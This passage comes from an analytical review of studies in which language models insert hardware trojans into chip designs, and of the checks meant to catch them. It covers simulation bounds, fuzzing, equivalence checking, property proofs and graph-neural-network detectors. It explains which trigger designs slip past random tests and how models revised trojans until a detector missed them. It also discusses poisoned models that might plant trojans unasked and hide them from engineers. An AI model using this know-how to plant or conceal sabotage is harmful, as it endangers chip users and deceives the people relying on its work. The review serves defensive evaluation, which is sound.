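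The results of 8 of 9 for GPT-4 and 15 of 15 for GPT-5 don't show progress between the two models, because the designs and the division of labour differed and GPT-5 also received a map of how data flows between signals. Thangellamudi and colleagues don't state whether each trojan came from a single request or whether they discarded failed attempts. Even if all 15 were first attempts, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level.

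Thangellamudi and colleagues also claim that their trojans consistently evade existing detection methods and resist hardware fuzzing, which searches for faults by feeding a design many automatically varied inputs. They cite earlier work on the limits of those methods but report no run of any detector on the 15 trojans, so the claim is still a prediction, though it may well be true for some detectors. Faruque and colleagues did run one detector, but five of their 14 trojans were in a design too large for it to finish within the time limit.

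Both studies may understate what models with design tools can do. Agents that can run these tools score much higher on ordinary RTL tasks than models without them, but in GHOST the model reviews its own answer without tools, and CITADEL runs its checks after the model has finished. A model that could simulate its own trojan would probably fix many of the failures in the GHOST table.

### A large processor, and trojans that a model graded itself

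The GHOST designs have at most 768 lines, whereas CVA6, the open-source processor used in *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design* (Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis, 2024), has about 28,500 lines in 96 files. The models of the time could not take in so much text at once, so a person asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 general questions about how such a processor works, used the answers to choose which files to show them, and then directed the changes step by step. For the trojan's payload, this narrowed the search from 96 files to one.

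The team loaded the altered processor onto an FPGA, started Linux and showed that an ordinary program could overwrite memory reserved for the operating system. This is stronger evidence than simulation that a trojan survives synthesis and works in a complete system. The trojan was also small, using 30 of the FPGA's configurable logic elements, compared with more than 72,000 for the whole processor.

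For several other attacks on the processor and on two encryption circuits, Kokolakis and colleagues report only the model's suggestions, not finished, tested trojans. They acknowledge that they used one general-purpose model and few designs. A person with a clear idea of the attack guided the model, so the experiment mainly shows how much a model can help an engineer who doesn't know a particular design, and it doesn't provide a success rate.

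SENTAUR, another framework from 2024, starts from the design's specification and a plain-language description of the effect that the trojan should have.

Sarkar, Arya and colleagues, in *NETLAM*, add a model that looks for vulnerable points in a design and another that compares the altered design with the original. They tried their system on Trust-Hub's AES design and report five new trojans, meaning ones absent from Trust-Hub's set of 28. Krieg graded none of those 28 as effective. The high severity scores for the new trojans are not independent evidence, because the system's own models assigned them, using a scoring system made for software vulnerabilities.

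One result in *NETLAM* casts doubt on whether the five trojans are valid. Sarkar and colleagues report that all five passed a formal equivalence check against the clean original. They take this as a sign of stealth and explain that such a check can miss a trojan that activates rarely. Simulation can miss one because it tries a limited number of inputs, but a complete equivalence proof covers every input, so a trojan that ever changes the circuit's outputs should fail it. Either the check was incomplete or wrongly set up, or these trojans never change an output. In the second case, they could do harm only through a side effect such as power consumption, if at all. A hand-written testbench that activated each trojan, like those in GHOST and CITADEL, would help to tell these cases apart.

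### Refusals

Companies train many language models to refuse requests for harmful code, and researchers who request trojans for testing have encountered such refusals. Thangellamudi and colleagues report that some models blocked their work entirely, though GPT-5 did not. Kokolakis and colleagues expected ethical objections from the models they used. Faruque and colleagues list the check at which each of their failed attempts stopped, and they report no refusals.

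Refusals make success rates hard to compare. Suppose a model accepts three of ten requests and writes a valid trojan each time. Its success rate is 30% of requests but 100% of attempts. The first figure understates the model's ability, and the second leaves out its refusals. A reader needs separate counts of requests, refusals, failed trojans and valid trojans.

Thangellamudi and colleagues give these numbers only for GPT-5. They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced unstable logic or triggers that activated too easily, but they give no counts and don't name the models that refused. The paper shows that GPT-5 was the most useful model for this project, but not how far the others fell short or whether the models that refused could have done the work.

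Repeating an experiment is also harder when the model may refuse. A company can change which requests its model refuses without changing how well the model writes RTL, so a later team could send the same requests and have them refused. Faruque and colleagues name the exact version of GPT-4 they used, which helps others repeat their experiment as long as OpenAI keeps that version available, while Thangellamudi and colleagues say only that they used "GPT-5".

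Refusals can also affect the test cases. If researchers can get trojans only from models that don't refuse, their collections will contain patterns typical of those models, such as the trigger pins in GPT-4's GHOST trojans. A detector that does well on such a collection may only have learned to recognise one model's style. Trust-Hub's human-written trojans had a similar problem, which new test cases were meant to reduce.

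### Ability and inclination

All these experiments measure whether a model can produce a trojan when a person asks for one. The results help in judging how much help a dishonest engineer could get and whether detector researchers can obtain test cases with little effort. Each GHOST attempt took only one or two seconds, but people still had to write a separate testbench for each trojan to show that it worked, so the models save less work than those times suggest.

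A model's success at inserting trojans on request does not show whether it would plant one in ordinary work. GPT-4 could write eight valid trojans out of nine when told to and still never write one for a customer who asks for a plain memory controller. Testing whether models plant trojans unasked would require ordinary requests that don't mention trojans, made under varied conditions. Neither GHOST nor CITADEL included such requests.

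A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either. A model might refuse an explicit request for a trojan but still write one because it was trained on poisoned data. It could also have learned to reproduce one particular trojan without being able to design others. It would then do badly across GHOST's nine combinations but still be dangerous to the firm that uses it.

The experiments also don't test whether a model can hide a trojan from its user. In GHOST and CITADEL, the user is the attacker and knows that the answer contains a trojan. GHOST had the model explain how its trojan worked, and a comment in CITADEL's example code marks where the trojan is. To deceive its user, a model would have to leave out such comments and give a convincing innocent explanation when an engineer asked about the extra logic. Testing this would require a reviewer who had not asked for a trojan, received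 both clean and infected designs, and could question the model about its code.

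## What simulation, comparison with a trusted original and formal proof can rule out

Engineers developed simulation, equivalence checking and formal proof to find mistakes, and they normally use them before any specialised trojan detector. Some of these methods also rule out whole classes of trojans. A simulated test catches a trojan only if the test activates it and a check then detects its effect.

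### What 100,000 silent tests prove

Suppose that a trojan activates in a random test with probability p. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

With N = 100,000, this comes to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. If no test activated anything, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is below that value. For other numbers of tests, the bound is roughly 3/N. Verkor's agent gave its encryption core about 100,000 random inputs, so at best those inputs can rule out hidden triggers with p above roughly 3 in 100,000, at the same confidence level.

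Deliberate triggers can easily be much rarer. If a trigger requires one particular 32-bit value, a random value activates it with probability 1/2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion. 100,000 random tests then have about one chance in 43,000 of activating it, and an engineer would need about 13 billion tests for a 95% chance. At 10,000 tests per second that takes 15 days, which a determined company could manage. For a 64-bit value, reaching the same 95% chance at that rate would take about 175 million years.

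Thangellamudi and colleagues also stopped at 100,000 random inputs when they tested their CITADEL trojans. They had told GPT-5 to keep the activation probability below 0.01%, but a trigger just under that limit would activate about ten times in 100,000 tests. The one trigger they print is rarer because it needs 16 bits to match. Its probability is 1 in 65,536 if each test loads fresh random data into an idle encryption core. On that assumption, 100,000 tests would activate it about 1.5 times on average, with a 22% chance of never activating it. A million tests would almost certainly activate it, and the wrong ciphertext would be easy to notice. This trojan may have stayed hidden only because the simulation was short. Most of the other 14 presumably have rarer triggers, since if all 15 were this likely to activate, the chance that none did would be about one in nine billion.

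The formula assumes that every test has the same independent chance of activating the trojan, which isn't true for some triggers. A trojan that waits for a million clock ticks will never activate in tests that reset the circuit after a thousand, however many tests the engineer runs. The formula also covers only activation, not detection. If a trojan sends a key to an output that the testbench doesn't check, the design can pass every test even though the trojan activates each time.

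### Test programs aimed at rare events

Engineers can improve the odds of finding a hidden flaw by writing tests for rare situations. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write such tests for processors that a customer buys as finished products, without the RTL. They first ran ordinary benchmark programs on an open-source processor to find rare internal events, such as a misaligned memory access. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote programs to cause those events, and the researchers used a simulator to check whether each program had succeeded. Finally, they ran the programs on two other processors, treating their RTL as unavailable.

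The programs caused 253 of 304 rare events on the first processor and 86 of 101 on the second. An event counted as rare if a one-bit signal spent at most 5% of the time in its less common state, or if a wider signal changed on at most 5% of clock ticks. Many trojan triggers are millions of times rarer. Hasan and colleagues also built triggers that need several events in sequence, with estimated joint probabilities as low as 5 in 10^16. The programs activated about 60% of these in the part of the first processor that fetches instructions, and nearly all of them in the decoder and arithmetic unit. Random inputs would hardly ever reach the rarest of these, so targeted tests can do much better than the formula for random tests suggests.

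They do so only for triggers made of events that somebody thought to target, which excludes comparisons with an arbitrary data value. In the open-source processor, the researchers also excluded signals that never changed during the benchmark runs, although a saboteur might well choose such a signal. Hasan and colleagues don't claim completeness, and their percentages measure only activation, so a customer would still need a way to recognise that the processor had done something wrong after a trigger was activated.

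### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a test, measures which parts of the circuit the test exercised, and keeps the test if it reached something new. It then makes small random changes to the tests it kept and runs those. The usual measure is coverage, such as the share of branches in the RTL that at least one test has taken.

How much coverage feedback helps a fuzzer depends on how the trigger is built. If a circuit checks a 32-bit value one byte at a time, in four successive branches, each correct byte changes the coverage. The fuzzer can then keep that byte and work on the next, so it finds the whole value in around a thousand tries. If the circuit compares all 32 bits at once, coverage may not change until the whole value is correct, and the fuzzer does only about as well as random testing.

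A fuzzer also needs some way to notice a wrong result, because hardware doesn't often crash when something goes wrong, as software does. Murali, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of hardware fuzzers, that fuzzers for RTL often need a reference model, usually a program that simulates the processor's instruction set. The other common option, which *GoldenFuzz* (2025) mentions, is to check the run against statements an engineer wrote beforehand. A reference model reproduces what a programmer can see, such as register values, and leaves out most of the circuit's internal details, so every register can match the model even when a trojan is leaking a key through small differences in timing. Some fuzzers look for timing differences directly, but most of those in the survey look for wrong results.

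Published coverage figures are hard to interpret. The fuzzer ChatFuzz reportedly reached 97.02% on one kind of coverage in 49 minutes, while an older fuzzer, TheHuzz, reached 75% in 30 hours. Murali and colleagues point out that such comparisons are hard to validate without standard definitions and test conditions, and warn that higher coverage does not necessarily mean better bug detection. The second problem is more serious for trojans, because a test suite can take every branch in a module and still never supply the one data value that triggers the trojan.

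The survey also compares how many tests different papers needed to find the same accidental flaws in CVA6, an open-source processor. One flaw lets the processor execute some illegal instructions. The original paper on TheHuzz reports 1.81 million tests before it found this flaw. TheHuzz isn't publicly available, so other teams rebuilt it for comparison. One team reports finding the flaw after 93 tests, and another after 1,480. These counts differ by a factor of almost 20,000 for nominally the same method, so readers can conclude very little from a report that a fuzzer ran a million tests and found nothing. The 3/N bound doesn't apply either, because a fuzzer's tests depend on one another.

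An engineer who suspects a particular part of the circuit can use a solver to find inputs that exercise it, rather than wait for a test to do so by chance. Saravanan and P D (2025), in *Logic Solver Guided Directed Fuzzing for Hardware Designs*, translate the RTL into gates and the gates into one logical formula. The engineer chooses some internal wires and the values they should take. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then finds inputs that produce those wire values or shows that none exist. On an AES encryption core with 159,175 gates, the solver produced 100 suitable inputs in 2.73 seconds.

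A solver can easily find an input that matches a 128-bit constant, whereas random tests would practically never find one. But someone must first specify which wires to examine. The published formula also describes the gates at a single moment, so a trigger that needs a long sequence of values would require a much larger formula. Saravanan and P D also worked on CITADEL, but the CITADEL paper doesn't report trying to find its trojans with this method.

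### Logic that almost never affects an output

If a trojan's trigger rarely occurs, the gates behind it seldom change anything outside the trojan. Two tools from 2013, FANCI and VeriTrust, tried to find trojans by searching for such gates, without needing a trusted original or having to activate the trojan.

FANCI estimates the fraction of all cases in which flipping one input wire of a piece of logic would flip the output. In a circuit that selects one of two signals, this fraction is one half for each input. In a comparison with a fixed 32-bit value, an input bit matters only if the other 31 bits already match, which happens in one case in 2^31. FANCI flags wires with unusually low fractions. VeriTrust looks for logic whose inputs never affected a result in any of the tests that engineers have already run.

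A low value is only a reason to look more closely, because legitimate logic that matches a single address or handles a rare error also scores low. Later trojan designs defeated both tools by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles and mixing it with ordinary logic, so a clean result from either tool is weak evidence that a careful attacker has not hidden a trojan.

### Comparison with a trusted original

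Equivalence checking avoids the problem of rare triggers because it checks whether any input can make two designs behave differently, rather than waiting for such an input to turn up.

An equivalence checker starts by pairing the inputs, outputs and registers of the trusted original with those of the new version. It then assumes that both designs receive the same inputs and that paired registers hold the same values. For each pair of outputs and each pair of next register values, it adds a gate that outputs 1 if the two differ. A solver then searches for a set of inputs and register values that makes at least one of these gates output 1. If no such set exists and both designs start in the same state, they will be in the same state after one clock tick, and therefore after every later one. If one exists, the solver returns it.

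If a trojan changes an output when one particular 128-bit value arrives, the solver can find that value, often quickly. A trojan that counts clock ticks adds registers that have no counterpart in the original. The tool has to allow those registers any value unless it can prove that some values are impossible, so it will normally report a difference. Some reported differences are false alarms because they start from register values that the circuit can never reach. But if a complete, correctly configured check finds the designs equivalent, no input sequence can make their compared outputs differ.

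The insertion experiments were well suited to an equivalence check because each began with a clean design. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that its starting designs are verified and free of malicious changes, and its system gives the clean design back to the language model when prompting it for a better-hidden trojan. But the pipeline checks the results with only a compiler, a testbench and a trained detector. GHOST and CITADEL likewise relied on compilation, simulation and synthesis. In these studies, a "stealthy" trojan is one that gets past tests or a trained detector. An engineer who had the original design could probably have found most of the working ones with an equivalence check.

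The exception is the formal check that Sarkar and colleagues ran with EQY, an open-source tool from the same family as Yosys. They tried it on trojans from Trust-Hub as well as their own, and it flagged seven of the ten Trust-Hub trojans for which they report results. They list two of the three it did not flag as side-channel trojans, which may leave every output unchanged, so passing them may have been the correct result.

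One of the five new trojans that passed the EQY equivalence check is especially hard to explain. Sarkar and colleagues describe it as always active and say it changes values in a lookup table of the AES circuit. AES uses its tables on every encryption, so a wrong value should corrupt many ciphertexts and show up even in a short simulation. The paper gives no settings for EQY, so a reader can't tell whether the check skipped the altered table or the code lacked the change that the model described. The result shows that an engineer should try the setup on a deliberate, obvious change before relying on a pass, but it is no reason to doubt equivalence checking in general.

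An equivalence check also flags every intended change in behaviour, so it best suits cases where a model has to make a module smaller or tidier without changing what it does. If the model has to add a feature, the two versions should differ, but an engineer can still use the tool to prove that they behave identically while the feature is switched off. That leaves much less to examine, although a trojan could be inside the feature itself. Changes in timing cause a similar problem, for example when a model speeds up a circuit by adding a register stage.

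### When the model wrote the first version

A company that asks a model for a new memory controller has a specification but no trusted original to compare the design with, so it cannot use the most powerful check in the insertion experiments, however good its tools are.

Some designs that have no trusted original can be compared with a substitute. A processor can be checked against a simulator of its instruction set, as VerCore was against Spike, and an AES core can be checked against the public standard that defines its output. Engineers can also write their own reference model in a language such as C and compare the RTL with it. This comparison covers only what the reference model describes, and someone trustworthy has to write that model. If the same language model writes both the RTL and the reference, it could put the same fault in each.

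An engineer could also ask two different models for the same design and investigate any differences in behavior. Murali and colleagues discuss the corresponding method for processors, in which a fuzzer runs the same tests on several implementations. It misses any error that all the implementations share. They also consider it impractical for a company with a single design, because it requires several processors. A language model can produce a second version with little effort, and an unrelated clean model would be unlikely to reproduce a poisoned model's secret trigger. But models can share training data, including poisoned examples. Two correct designs may also take different numbers of clock cycles, so the engineer would have to work out which differences are harmless.

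Once a team approves a first version, that version can serve as the original for later ones. Equivalence checking can then catch a trojan that someone adds during a rewrite, but not one that was already in the approved version.

### Proving stated properties

Even without a trusted original to compare against, a formal tool can prove individual statements about a design, such as that `clear` always sets the two-bit counter to zero. Such a statement is called a property, or an assertion when it is written into the code. The tool proves the property for all inputs, returns an example that violates it, or runs out of time.

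Whether a proof catches a trojan depends on the exact property being proved. In the block that guards an encryption key, the unused fourth mode value leads to the factory test. An engineer might state that the key is readable only while the circuit is in its factory-test branch. The tool would prove this, because the fourth value also puts the circuit in that branch. If the engineer instead stated that the key is readable only when the two mode bits have the value that the specification assigns to the factory test, the tool would report the fourth value as a violation.

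Checking a property about secrets often requires comparing two runs of the same design. If a debug output must not reveal the key, two runs with different keys and otherwise identical inputs must produce the same debug output. A tool can compare two copies of the design and search for a case in which the outputs differ. This is similar to equivalence checking but doesn't require a trusted original. Information-flow tracking can check similar properties by labeling the key as secret, following the label through every gate whose output might depend on the key, and reporting any forbidden output that the label reaches.

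Proving that a key can't reach an output works well against a trojan that copies the key to a debug port, since the engineer doesn't have to guess the trigger. But the ciphertext has to depend on the key, so the engineer must exempt that output, and a trojan might leak the key through it. A trojan that stops the chip or corrupts its results may not move any secret, in which case the design would still satisfy every secrecy property.

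For a few designs, checking one general property can reveal many different trojans. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 formal method for accelerators whose answer to each request should not depend on earlier requests. The method checks whether the accelerator gives the same answer to the same request after two different histories. A trojan that waits for a certain earlier sequence of requests fails this check, whatever its payload. The method found complex trojans in Trust-Hub's accelerators without a trusted original. It can't detect a trojan that reacts only to the current request, and it wouldn't work for a processor, whose results are supposed to depend on what it did before.

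### Properties written by a language model

Writing properties is slow, and Murali and colleagues warn that people who write them by hand can overlook unusual cases. Several teams therefore use language models to write them. Ghimire and colleagues describe one such system, LASA, which reads a chip's specification and writes security properties for a commercial formal tool. It then uses the tool's coverage reports to improve its next attempt. LASA reached roughly 88% coverage and found five bugs in the Hack@DAC 2024 contest's version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

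LASA's five real findings in a complete chip are good evidence that model-written properties can be useful, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of bugs it missed. The 88% coverage figure measures how much of the design the properties touch, not the share of possible trojans that would violate a property. A property can touch a register without restricting what a trojan does to it.

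LASA also tries to avoid vacuous proofs, in which a property holds only because the situation it covers has been ruled out by assumption. Suppose a property requires the key to be unreadable in mode four, but the engineer has set the tool to assume that mode four never occurs. The tool will report a proof without having checked what the circuit does in that mode. A long list of proven properties from a language model can look reassuring even if many of the proofs are vacuous.

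Knechtel and colleagues write that connecting a requirement in prose with what the RTL means is still a key challenge. They report that models invent fewer conditions when engineers switch off random sampling. They also describe a system that keeps extending a testbench until it exercises almost every transition between a circuit's control states. Both methods help with accidental flaws, but for deliberate flaws it matters more who writes the properties to be proved. A saboteur who wrote them would leave out the one that reveals the flaw, so they should come from a person or from an unrelated model that works from the specification and hasn't seen the RTL.

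### Limits of scale

Simulation always produces some result, but it slows down as the design grows. Murali and colleagues cite an estimate that simulating a processor's RTL takes 79 times as long as simulating its instruction set. Equivalence checking works well on large designs if most registers have counterparts in the trusted original, because the tool can then split the problem into many small comparisons. Reorganising the registers makes checking harder, and large multipliers are hard to check even without that change.

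Large designs are hardest for property checking, since a property may depend on how thousands of registers change over many clock ticks. Engineers often settle for a bounded proof, which covers a fixed number of ticks after reset. A bounded proof of 50 ticks is complete for those 50 but can't rule out a trojan that activates on the 51st. Engineers may also prove properties of one block at a time, using assumptions about the signals it receives from neighbouring blocks, which must also be proved. Combining formal tools with fuzzing helps to reach difficult parts of a circuit, but Murali and colleagues found that these hybrids don't scale easily either. Readers of a report therefore need to know whether a property listed as "not violated" was fully proved, or whether the tool reached a fixed limit or ran out of time.

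| Check | What it needs | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | A testbench that can recognise wrong outputs | With 95% confidence, a random test would expose a fault with probability below about 3/N | Rarer triggers, long waits, effects that the testbench ignores |
| Tests aimed at rare events | A list of events to cause | Those events produced no visible fault in these tests | Events missing from the list, and arbitrary data values |
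| Fuzzing | Coverage feedback, plus a reference model or stated properties | The tests that ran showed no fault | Wide comparisons, effects outside the reference model |
| FANCI and VeriTrust | The design; for VeriTrust, also its test runs | No logic looked suspiciously unused by that tool's measure | Trojans designed to defeat these tools |
| Equivalence checking | A trusted original with the same intended behaviour | The compared outputs match for every input sequence | Flaws in the original, side channels, outputs left out of the comparison |
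| Property checking | Correct statements and assumptions | Those statements hold for all inputs, or up to a fixed number of ticks | Anything that nobody stated |
| Information-flow tracking | A list of secrets and forbidden outputs | No marked secret reaches those outputs | Leaks through exempted outputs, sabotage that moves no secret |

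## Graph-based detectors against trojans written by language models

Some trojan detectors are neural networks that researchers train on designs labelled clean or infected and then use to classify new designs. Such a detector needs no trusted original, no list of properties and no input that activates the trigger. In principle, this suits designs that a language model wrote from scratch, which have no earlier version to compare against. GHOST and TrojanGYM both tested their trojans on one such detector, GNN4TJ, or on a version of it.

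### From Verilog to a verdict

*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how GNN4TJ turns a chip design into a data-flow graph. A program first merges the design's files and flattens the modules into a single piece of code. Pyverilog, an open-source parser, then identifies what each signal depends on. The graph's nodes are signals, constants and operations, and its links show what feeds into what.

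For the two-bit counter in the first section, the graph would start at `value` and lead to a choice controlled by `clear`. One branch is the constant zero. The other is a second choice, controlled by `run`, between the old value and an addition. A trojan typically adds a comparison for its trigger and a choice between the normal value and an altered one for its payload. Circuits without trojans also contain many comparisons and choices, so the network has to learn which arrangements suggest a trojan.

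In GNN4TJ, each node starts with a list of numbers that records its operation type. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), a survey, lists no other feature for this detector, so the network can't use signal names, even suspicious ones.

Next, the network mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, a step called graph convolution. If X is a table of these numbers with one row per node, one layer computes

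X′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) X W).

A is a table that has a 1 wherever two nodes are linked. Adding the identity matrix I includes each node's own numbers in the calculation. D contains the number of links at each node and keeps nodes with many links from dominating. W contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. According to the survey, GNN4TJ has two of these layers, so a node's final numbers depend only on the part of the circuit within two links of it.

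The network then scores all the nodes and keeps a fixed share of them, for example the top 60%. It combines the numbers for these nodes into one list for the whole design by taking the sum, average or maximum of each column. A small conventional network turns that list into probabilities for "clean" and "infected", and the design gets the more probable label. The label applies to the whole design, so an engineer who gets an alarm still has to find the trojan.

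Small trojans are hard to detect with this method. If a trojan adds a dozen nodes to a graph of many thousands, an average over the nodes hardly changes. A maximum can detect a single unusual node, but trojan-free designs have unusual nodes too.

*HW2VEC* (2021) introduced an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Irvine, that makes such graphs and summaries from RTL or netlists. It can also use a syntax tree, which follows the grammar of the code instead of the flow of data (*Technical Report for HW2VEC*, 2021). The GHOST researchers chose this detector because few others for RTL are open-source, but an attacker can download it too.

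### What an F1 score leaves out

Yasaei and colleagues report that GNN4TJ detects 97% of trojans in RTL and 84% in netlists, on an expanded version of Trust-Hub. *Unleashing GHOST* reports an F1 score of 0.926 for HW2VEC on trojans from Trust-Hub. It also reports that rerunning HW2VEC on the toolkit's own data reproduced the published accuracy.

F1 combines two other measures. Recall is the share of infected designs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean:

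F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 0.926 could mean that precision and recall are both 92.6%. It could also mean that the detector flags every infected design but about 14% of its alarms are false, or that it never raises a false alarm but misses about 14% of the trojans. These detectors would suit different purposes.

F1 also depends on the share of test designs that are infected. If 80% are, a program that labels every design infected without examining it has a recall of 100%, a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89, nearly as high as HW2VEC's. A reader therefore needs to know how many clean designs were in the test and how many of them the detector flagged.

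High scores are also easy to get on Trust-Hub. A network could learn to recognise giveaways such as the extra ports that Krieg criticised. Many Trust-Hub trojans also share the same host circuits, so a test design may closely resemble designs in the training data unless researchers separate the two sets by host.

### GHOST's claim of 100% evasion

Faruque and colleagues ran HW2VEC, with its developers' published weights, on the 14 valid trojans from GHOST. They ran the scans on a laptop and stopped any that took longer than four hours. In their 2024 abstract, they report that 100% of the trojans evaded detection.

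The detector finished only nine of the 14 scans, and it called all nine designs clean. Five were memory controllers and four were serial ports. The five scans of the encryption core timed out. The abstract of the 2025 journal version limits the 100% figure to trojans whose scans finished in time.

A scan that times out neither detects a trojan nor misses one, so the number that get through depends on company policy. Nine of the 14 trojans (64%) would get through if the company refused to approve a design until its scan finished, and all 14 would if it approved the design anyway.

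The encryption core has less than twice as many lines as the serial port, but it synthesises to 169,168 cells, compared with 329 for the serial port. Its code probably reuses a few modules many times, and flattening would add a copy to the graph for each use. Even the scans that finished took between seven and eleven minutes, whereas Yasaei and colleagues report 21.1 milliseconds for RTL. The journal version attributes the difference to slower hardware, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of about 20,000. The two figures may cover different steps; for example, only one may include building the graph.

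The choice of designs matters more than the speed. The journal version acknowledges that HW2VEC's training data included AES circuits but no memory controllers or serial ports. The detector gave no verdicts on the AES designs, so all its verdicts were on kinds of design missing from its training data. Sreekumar and colleagues similarly argue that, because nobody retrained the detector, its failure mainly reflects unfamiliar data rather than how well the trojans were hidden.

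The trojans support this reading. HW2VEC missed even the trojan that enlarged the memory controller by 41%. Before the researchers renamed the signals, a simple text search for suspicious names would have done better than the neural network.

Nine scans are also too few to show that the detector never works. Nine misses in a row are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 28%, at one-sided 95% confidence, by the same formula as for random tests that never activate a trojan.

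Even that bound assumes the nine trojans were independent, but they were in only two host designs. Infected versions of one memory controller have nearly identical graphs, so a network that classifies one as clean will tend to classify the others the same way. If the nine scans amounted to only two independent observations, the same calculation would allow a detection rate of up to 78%. The experiment shows that a downloaded detector can fail completely on unfamiliar designs. It doesn't support the journal version's broader conclusion that language models may soon let attackers make undetectable trojans with little effort.

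### Retraining the detector

Sreekumar and colleagues then built an improved detector, Robust-GNN4TJ. They say the original was trained on only 23 public designs. They randomly selected 884 clean designs from VeriGen, a dataset of Verilog code, and used GPT-4 and the GHOST framework to insert four types of trojan into each. The trojans corrupt results, leak data, stop the circuit or waste power.

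This gave the team 3,536 training designs labelled "infected", exactly four for each clean one. In the original GHOST experiment, GPT-4 failed in one of its nine attempts to insert a trojan. Unless the team repeated or repaired failed insertions, some of the "infected" designs probably contain no working trojan.

Sreekumar and colleagues first trained a single network on all the data. It no longer timed out on the encryption core, but it missed all 14 GHOST trojans, even though its training data had four infected designs for every clean one. They plotted the network's summaries of its training designs and found that the clean and infected ones overlapped noticeably, as one would expect if a small trojan leaves most of the graph unchanged.

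They then trained four networks, each on the clean designs and one type of trojan. The combined detector flags a design as infected if any of the four networks does. It caught seven of the 14 GHOST trojans, including two of the five in the encryption core. It caught five of the six trojans that stop the circuit, but only one of the four that leak data and one of the four that corrupt results.

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 60%, or six of ten trojans. This excludes the four trojans that corrupt results, because the networks could hardly tell them from clean designs. Excluding the hardest cases after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is, and an engineer checking a suspicious design can't exclude them without knowing which type of trojan to expect. The detection rate for all types is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 77%.

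The test was also fairly favourable to the detector, because the trojans used for training and testing all came from the GHOST framework. The detector caught four of GPT-4's eight trojans and three of the six by the other two models, so there is no sign that it learned GPT-4's style in particular.

Sreekumar and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for Robust-GNN4TJ, and all 14 designs in this test were infected. The rule that any one network can raise the alarm makes this a serious omission. Suppose that each network wrongly flags 5% of clean designs, independently of the others. The combined detector then flags

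1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

of clean designs. If the four networks always make their mistakes on the same designs, the rate stays at 5%. It can't fall below the rate of the worst network. Requiring two alarms instead of one would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more trojans.

Without results on clean designs, the seven detections don't show that the detector can recognise a trojan. Flagging designs by coin toss would also catch seven of the 14 on average. Robust-GNN4TJ is probably better than that, since the summaries from the four separate networks form clearer clusters, but the clusters don't show how often it would raise false alarms on new designs.

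### When the attacker can try again

An attacker whose trojan is detected can change it and try again. Yasaei and colleagues describe more than one round of this. For example, FANCI caught trojans that had evaded an earlier tool, UCI, and attackers then found a way past FANCI. Sreekumar and colleagues cite AttackGNN, which showed in 2024 that small changes to a circuit's structure can defeat detectors based on graph networks.

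TrojanGYM automates inserting trojans and revising them to evade detection. Four language models each tried to insert four types of trojan into four designs: a memory design, an AES encryption core, a serial port and a RISC-V processor. Each model had up to four tries at each of its 16 combinations of trojan type and design, and could revise a trojan that the detector, Robust-GNN4TJ, had flagged. The trojans evaded the detector in 23 of the 64 cases (36%). The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 11 of its 16.

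These figures come from the third version of the paper, and an earlier version gives different ones. The third version's abstract still mentions evasion rates of up to 83.33%, although no model's overall rate in the results is that high.

Sreekumar and colleagues subtract 36% from 100% to report a detection rate of 64%, up from 0% in GHOST. But the 41 combinations that make up the 64% include many designs that didn't compile or failed their testbench, and those shouldn't count as detections. Recounting the results by outcome gives a different result.

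| Outcome | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never passed the compiler and testbench | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 |
| Flagged, then broken by a revision | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Flagged on all four tries | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Evaded | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 23 |

Only 41 of the 64 combinations ever produced a design for the detector to judge, and 23 of those 41 (56%) eventually evaded it. Excluding the four that broke during revision raises the figure to 62%. Sreekumar and colleagues report that 40% of the combinations, or roughly 26, failed on syntax or in the testbench, and excluding those gives 61%. About 60% of the usable designs therefore evaded the detector, whereas a reader of the paper's summary would expect 36%.

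The recount relies on a table that may contain mistakes. In the paper's worked example, the detector flags a trojan that Llama wrote in the memory design, but the table lists that combination as failing the earlier checks on every try.

The detector did much better on first tries, flagging 33 of the 41 usable designs (80%). Most of the evasions came only after a revision, so a test that gives the attacker one try would have made the same detector look far stronger. Claude gained the most from revision. Of the 12 combinations in which it produced a usable design, it evaded the detector in two on the first try and in 11 by the fourth.

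The detector flagged all 14 usable processor designs on the first try and 12 of them on all four tries, whereas 21 of 27 usable combinations on the other three designs evaded it. Trojans in the processor may be easier to recognise, or the detector may flag this processor whether or not it contains a trojan. In the second case, most of its consistent detections would not be evidence that it can recognise trojans. Running it once on the clean processor would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

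The evasion results may also be overstated, because Sreekumar and colleagues don't describe testing whether each trojan activates. In GHOST, six of the 21 designs that compiled and passed their testbenches contained trojans that didn't work. A model that revises a trojan to avoid detection might also break it by accident, and failing to detect a broken trojan matters little. The share of working trojans that evaded Robust-GNN4TJ is therefore unknown.

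The experiment also assumes that the attacker can run the detector as often as needed. This is realistic for a downloadable tool like HW2VEC, but a company could keep its own detector secret. A defender could also retrain the detector on the trojans that evaded it. Sreekumar and colleagues describe retraining as part of how attackers and defenders adapt to each other, but they report no result for a detector retrained on the 23 trojans that evaded detection.

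### Rules for reading a detection rate

- The denominator should be the number of working trojans that the detector scanned. Refusals, broken designs and inactive trojans measure the language model and not the detector.

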